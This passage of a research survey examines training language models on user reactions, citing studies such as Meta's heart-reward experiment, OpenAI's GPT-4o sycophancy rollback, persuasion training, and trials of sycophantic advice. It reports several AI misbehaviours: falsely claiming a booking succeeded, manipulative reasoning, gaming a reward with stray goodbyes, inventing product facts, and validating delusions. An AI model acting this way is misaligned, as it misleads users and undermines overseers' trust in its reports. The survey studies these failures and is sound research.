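In the booking setting, the tool's error message was in the text the model received, so ignorance of the failure cannot explain why it claimed success. Williams and colleagues also looked for intent by having a model trained on personal-problem conversations write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning was sometimes openly manipulative, but the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the researchers drew no firm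 conclusion about intent. They call the pattern motivated reasoning, because the model found justifications for whatever training had rewarded.

A false booking confirmation does the same harm to someone who relies on it whether or not the model intended to mislead. Intent matters more for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. A model that has only learned to repeat a phrase raters preferred may stop misleading people when the setting changes, while one that plans around what the user can see may find another way to mislead them.

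A detector that catches deliberate deception may miss the unintended kind. Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to look for incorrect programs. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Perhaps this model did not internally distinguish its wrong programs from its correct ones, in which case the wrong programs were mistakes rather than lies. Or it may have distinguished them in a way the probe could not detect. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues reported are another reason to be cautious about this result.

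## What happens when users' own reactions become the reward

Williams and colleagues had language models simulate the users whose ratings supplied the reward. A company with a popular assistant can use real people instead. Its users tap a thumbs-up, ask for a different answer, keep typing or come back the next day, and the company can use each of these actions as a label at almost no cost.

### What a reaction records

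Paid raters follow written instructions and must judge every pair of answers they are assigned, whereas users usually see a single answer and react only if they feel like it. Few do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied "love" reactions on Meta's AI assistant, which users leave by holding a finger on a message and picking a heart. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one.

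| Signal | Who gives it | When | What it is about | What the developer never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Every hired rater | Right after reading | Two or more answers to one prompt | How the answer worked out for a person who needed it |
| Thumbs or heart | The few users who choose to | Soon after reading, often as they leave | One answer, or the mood of the whole conversation | What silent users thought, and how the same user would have reacted to another answer |
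| Public vote | Visitors who choose to vote | Right after reading | Two answers to the visitor's own prompt | Whether the winning answer was true or useful |
| Further messages | Everyone who keeps typing | During the conversation | The conversation so far | Whether they are enjoying it or correcting a misunderstanding |
| Return visits | Everyone who comes back | Days or weeks later | The product as a whole | Which answers brought them back |

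Because reacting is voluntary, hearts depend on whether an answer makes people want to react as well as whether it satisfies them. Suppose people ask for help with a letter to a difficult landlord. A practical answer satisfies 90% of them, and 0.2% of the satisfied ones leave a heart. A warmer but less useful answer satisfies 50%, and 2% of those leave one. The practical answer then gets a heart 0.18% of the time and the warm one 1% of the time, so a reward model trained on hearts would favour the answer that satisfies fewer people. More data would not help, because the model would be predicting the hearts correctly. Most users also react before they know whether the letter worked.

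Han and colleagues tested one of these differences, the missing second answer. They took the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as chosen or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting raters' preferences than one trained on the pairs. But the labels still came from paid raters who had seen both answers, so the test does not measure the effect of letting people decide whether to respond.

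### Rewarding longer conversations and return visits

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and companions, ran an early large test of such rewards. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each reply, the chatbot generated four candidates and the app sent the one that a reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. The researchers compared three small reward models. One predicted whether the user would write again, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Separate groups of new users talked with each version for 30 days. The table compares these groups with users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

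| The reward model predicts that the user will | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on return visits. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the online feed allows for this result, since a long conversation doesn't necessarily make the user want to come back. Irvine and colleagues treated both measures as signs of enjoyment and did not ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time. Their preprint still has placeholders for some results, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

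They also tried star ratings. Users gave the top rating, four stars, to 84.3% of the messages they rated. Reward models trained to avoid the worst-rated replies lengthened conversations by about 9 to 10%, while one trained to favor four-star replies had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points).

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then used this reward model and two others, trained on paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

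| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

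The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages mean little. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the 0.25 gap between the first and last versions means annotators would choose the first version's answer about 56% of the time.

The rise in goodbyes shows how a model can learn a shortcut from user data. People often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, and sometimes answered gibberish or a plain "ok" with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Someone who likes a warm goodbye at the end of a chat does not want one in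 the middle, so the early farewells were a model error. Chai's first reward model would have discouraged them, because its labels count the last reply of every conversation as a failure. Developers treat both hearts and continued conversation as signs of satisfaction, but the two can push a model in opposite directions.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias against refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

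### What users know that annotators don't

Han and colleagues argue for user signals despite these problems. Annotators apply researchers' guidelines, while users have their own purposes. The tenant with the difficult landlord knows whether the letter fits her situation, but a contractor judging it has to guess.

User signals can also predict how the public will react to a new model. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's assistant, none trained to earn hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried it.

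It is less clear whether hearts reflect anything deeper. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. Sociable people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back, which could explain the link. Even if hearts caused people to return, the increase in hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

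Users' reactions may be more useful for finding failures than successes. In Chai's experiment, avoiding replies that users rejected retained more users than prolonging conversations did, and avoiding the lowest ratings worked better than seeking the highest. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review of an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

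### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI trains such models with several rewards at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, how much users like the answers, and how well the answers follow the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of more recent data and of memory, which carries information over from earlier conversations.

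Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares responses to two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

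The A/B test could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because it relied on the same kinds of user reaction. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in the test too. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about testing a model on the same people whose judgements trained it.

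OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) recounts that by the weekend users were complaining about inappropriate praise. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

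OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller review on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that the changes to feedback, memory and data had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

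For example, suppose the combined reward for a frank answer is 0.4 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. If the base policy writes both answers equally often, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 writes the frank answer 98% of the time before the changes and 88% after any one of them. With all three, flattery has the higher reward and the frank answer's share falls to 12%, a reversal that testing each change separately would miss.

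OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, which tests it had run and why it had decided to launch. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. The company did not publish the weights on its rewards, rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or results from a model trained without the thumbs data. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it knew, not in general. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that the thumbs data appeared to be a new influence on training, since OpenAI had collected it for years. But OpenAI had described such feedback in its first post as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so it is unclear how much of the thumbs reward was new in April.

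OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It would test for sycophancy before release, give its testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That would help with answers that people soon regret liking, but people who come to depend on flattery may keep reporting that they are satisfied for a long time.

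### Before and after the rollback

The trouble seems to have started before the April update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a reconstruction by Hill and Valentino-DeVries published in the New York Times in November 2025, reports that in March of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman complained in April that the "last couple" of updates had made the model too sycophantic. Restoring the previous version may therefore have removed only part of the problem.

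Reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI itself said that users had simply liked the model. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Individual cases cannot show how often ChatGPT caused such harm.

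When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. They valued the older model's conversational tone and emotional responsiveness, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week the model disappeared. In over 33% of them, users said it was more than a tool, and in 22% they described it as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026).

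On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million. Most users would have needed a subscription to choose it. The campaign #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported that some users began building their own versions.

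These protests complicate the idea that people choose warm replies and regret it later. The protesters had used GPT-4o for months, had tried its successor and said publicly what they wanted. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds, according to Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. Some protesters may therefore have knowingly preferred the more agreeable model. But they were a small group who chose to speak up. They were also defending the GPT-4o they had long used, not the late-April version, which lasted only a few days.

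### Competing for simulated audiences

A model can also learn from approval when its job is to persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each message was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages and gave their reasons. The researchers trained each model to imitate the messages that won a majority. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

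The simulated audience preferred the second method's messages to the original model's in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check messages from before and after training against the source material. The last two columns average the relative changes over both models and both methods. Audience 2 had demographic profiles, such as age and income, instead of biographies.

| Problem | Qwen, second method | Llama, second method | Average change, audience 1 | Average change, audience 2 |
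|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71.1% | +9.2% |

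In one sales pitch, the trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

The abstract's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen, whose posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, while its posts also became more popular. Qwen misrepresented more products after training, but its sales barely improved. In this experiment, models often became less truthful as they won more approval, but either could happen without the other, and the results for disinformation and harmful encouragement depended heavily on the audience.

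The simulated buyers predicted real people's choices fairly well. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, and the simulated buyers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. But the simulated buyers saw only the messages, so they could not penalise invented details. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can, because they can draw on outside knowledge. For example, a shopper who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review.

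### Public votes as a reward

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for one of two answers from unnamed models, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a public ranking. A high ranking brings publicity, so developers have a reason to release whichever version of a model gets the most votes. Choosing a version this way is like best-of-n sampling applied to whole models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It then entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the public leaderboard, but released a different version for download.

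Choosing the highest score among many versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be luck, but a company that can hide the lower score benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

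Developers can also train directly on prompts and votes from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

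The Arena's organisers have tried to correct for voters' taste in style. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry rule:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × difference in style,

where style covers length and formatting, such as headings and lists, and the votes determine β. Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes longer answers and β times the difference is 0.3. The longer answers win 57% of votes, and the corrected ranking places the models level. When the organisers introduced this correction in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

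The correction can go too far when an answer is longer because it covers more of the question. It also doesn't adjust for agreement, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the Arena's voters tend to favour answers that agree with them.

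## Whether the answers people prefer serve them well

A preference for agreeable answers would do little harm if those answers served people as well as frank ones. To test this, researchers need to know which answers people prefer and how those people fare afterwards by some other standard, ideally their own later judgement. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both, mostly in personal advice and companionship.

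### Advice about conflicts with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared people with 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models. They used another language model to check each response for an explicit verdict on what the user had done or planned to do, then calculated the share of those verdicts that favored the user.

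The researchers used three collections of prompts. The first had 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, on which people took the asker's side in 39% of verdicts. The second had 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had voted against the writer, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

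Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline of 39%, and on the advice requests the average difference is 48. That puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A ratio also couldn't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human baseline is zero. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* nevertheless took the figure as a ratio, "49 percent more likely", which would put the models at about 58%.

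The 87% covers only answers that gave an explicit verdict, which the median model did on 885 of the 3,027 requests. The figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts where the vote went against the writer, though some individual readers may have disagreed with the vote.

Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. Each compared a sycophantic reply, which endorsed what the participant had done, with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit posts and read a reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was after a sycophantic reply than after a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

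| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed the effect on people's judgement.

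Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated inclination, and the experiments did not track whether participants actually used the model again.

Many participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, and those who thought their adviser more objective were more strongly affected. Stanford (2026) suggests that people missed the flattery because the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic language instead. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

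The experiments cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because they compared flattering replies only with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Two of the same researchers also worked on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

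Perhaps people already favour their own side when they consult an assistant, and only disagreement changes their view. In that case, an agreeable assistant does harm mainly by failing to offer a useful challenge. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person any more than before.

### Whether friends would have been franker

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University discussed the paper in a letter titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which Science published in July 2026. Meng accepted that the experiments linked affirming replies to people's later intentions, but questioned the human baselines. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the main objection, that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where they also flatter each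 other.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that every baseline is imperfect and the right one depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider. Judgements from online crowdworkers gave similar results. They called it an open question whether a comparison with close friends would narrow or widen the gap.

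The dispute affects the comparison between models and people more than it affects the experiments, which compared one reply with another. Sycophantic advice could still make people less willing to apologise even if friends flatter just as much. In that case, the assistant would be no worse than the friends it replaces, but it wouldn't offer anything they don't.

### Ratings in the moment and regret afterwards

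Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for evidence of what people had done (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. By this definition, a doctor has disempowerment potential over a patient because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but whether she disempowers the patient depends on how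 she uses that control.

A smaller model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives some of the rates below in its summary of the research. The last column counts conversations with signs that the effect had occurred, including both moderate and severe cases.

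| Type | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

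The rates were much higher for some topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% on software development. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives and officials were conspiring against him.

The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average for all three types. When there were signs that the effect had occurred, the share was well below average for value judgements and actions, but still above average for reality distortion.

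In some of the action cases, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or helped write, then came back upset. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the most direct evidence that people can like an answer and later regret acting on it.

The low ratings do not show how often people regret using what Claude wrote. The researchers identified many of these cases because people expressed regret, so low ratings are to be expected. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that Claude wrote, 900 are glad they did, and 20 of the other 100 come back to complain. If the classifier identifies only those 20 conversations, the ratings will be poor even though most people were satisfied. But people who regret a message may never tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably underestimates.

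The severe rates are also less certain than they look. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

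The study is observational. Anthropic supplied the data and the model that labelled it, and two of the four authors were from Anthropic. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker conversation. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

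They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. From 3,600 invented conversations, they selected the 360 most likely to elicit such answers and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. As n increased, the share of disempowering answers among those picked hardly changed.

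By the rule for best-of-n sampling given earlier, a constant share means that disempowering answers ranked about the same as the others on average. Users' ratings favored these answers. The reward model did not, but it also did not correct the policy's existing tendency to produce them. The constant share could also result from strong effects in opposite directions on different prompts cancelling out. In addition, the grader sometimes classified similar responses differently for no apparent reason.

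### Liking and wanting over a month

People can want something more than they like it. A man may still open a game every evening weeks after he stopped enjoying it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting can persist or grow while liking fades.

In *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk described this sort of conflict as people disagreeing with themselves, and noted that stated and revealed preferences often differ over an AI system's social abilities. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens over time by recruiting 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

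The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion, personal disclosures and interest in the user's life. They found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponded to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm). They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

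After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout.

Developers usually collect ratings from a single conversation, which would therefore overstate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run. These ratings would still put the chatbots in the right order, since the warmer versions were still rated higher after a month. If both trends stayed linear, the gap would close after about 12 more conversations, but the trial was too short to test this.

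Wanting changed differently. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Those who had used the warmer versions also scored about 6 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot.

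To see whether liking and wanting came apart in individuals, the researchers followed each person's ratings over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Most of them would probably have followed the same pattern with a colder chatbot, since the researchers estimate that the warmer versions caused one additional case for every 23 people, or about 4 percentage points. Among people who had a warm chatbot and also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one additional case for every 11. Sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations is a weak sign of dependency, since people also feel sad when a good holiday ends.

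The warmer versions of the chatbot briefly improved people's mood but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial gives little support to the claim that a warm chatbot leaves people worse off, but it also found no lasting benefit, even though people found the warmth appealing.

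Advice may follow a similar pattern. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported acting on an AI system's personal advice after a 20-minute conversation. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. However, *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which few people adopted poorly justified moral advice.

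### Weeks of agreement and weeks of ChatGPT

A chatbot can be warm while telling someone he is wrong. To study agreement separately from warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues gave three chatbots the same instructions on tone but had one affirm the user's views, one stay neutral and one challenge them. In their longest study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot.

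At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this seems to account for part of the drop in satisfaction.

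In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Together, the two studies come close to showing that people prefer an assistant that leaves them slightly worse off by their own account. But different people took part in each study, so nobody knows whether the people who would choose the sycophantic chatbot are the ones whose satisfaction falls.

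A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

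People talked longest with the expressive voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, users of this voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, although they should have fared worst if engaging design harmed people. The adjustment makes this comparison harder to interpret, because the voice itself affected how long people talked.

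Across all conditions, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that participants received $100 for completing the study. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, so the trial shows little about how much people would have chosen to talk.

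People also seem to want only so much agreement or warmth. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a chatbot that researchers had made more sycophantic slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary version. The ordinary version may already have been as sycophantic as they wanted, so this result doesn't show that they disliked sycophancy altogether. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern with warmth. People liked a strength of 0.5 best and reacted against 1.0. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so training on accurate predictions of people's ratings would still make it warmer, but only up to about 0.5.

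### The objection from autonomy

All these studies treat some outcomes as bad for people, and a critic can reasonably ask who decided that. Someone who has had a dreadful week may want comfort more than analysis, and most people would think a friend tactless for not noticing. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy that makes people want to use an assistant. The campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that some users would miss that empathy.

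People's choices among three chatbots provide some evidence for this view. Those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic chatbot for what it does well, without believing it was impartial.

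The outcome measures reflect researchers' values, too. Cheng and colleagues count willingness to apologise as a good outcome. That makes sense for the imagined disputes, since Reddit readers had judged the writers to be in the wrong. But nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the third experiment's real conflicts. A woman whose partner has bullied her for years may be better off if she feels more in the right and apologises less.

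Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by each person's own values, which should avoid this problem, but a language model had to decide what counted as disempowering. In the reward-model test, if a user asked for a moral opinion, a direct answer counted as disempowering, while refusing or turning the question back to the user did not. Some people would find the refusal more disrespectful. The researchers accept that deferring to an adviser is not harmful in itself, and that users' high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

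If people's choices express what they value, a developer who trains an assistant to withhold the answers they choose is being paternalistic, and may also be less well informed than they are. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more accurately through choices than through written instructions, partly because they struggled to put their preferences into words. They often did not recognise which method served them better. The paper does not settle what to do when people's choices conflict with their statements.

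One reply is to judge an answer by whether the person later regrets having followed it. That standard is her own, so it does not require anyone else to decide whether she should have apologised or wanted comfort. Few studies use it:

| Study | Length of use | How it judged the outcome | Was regret a main measure? |
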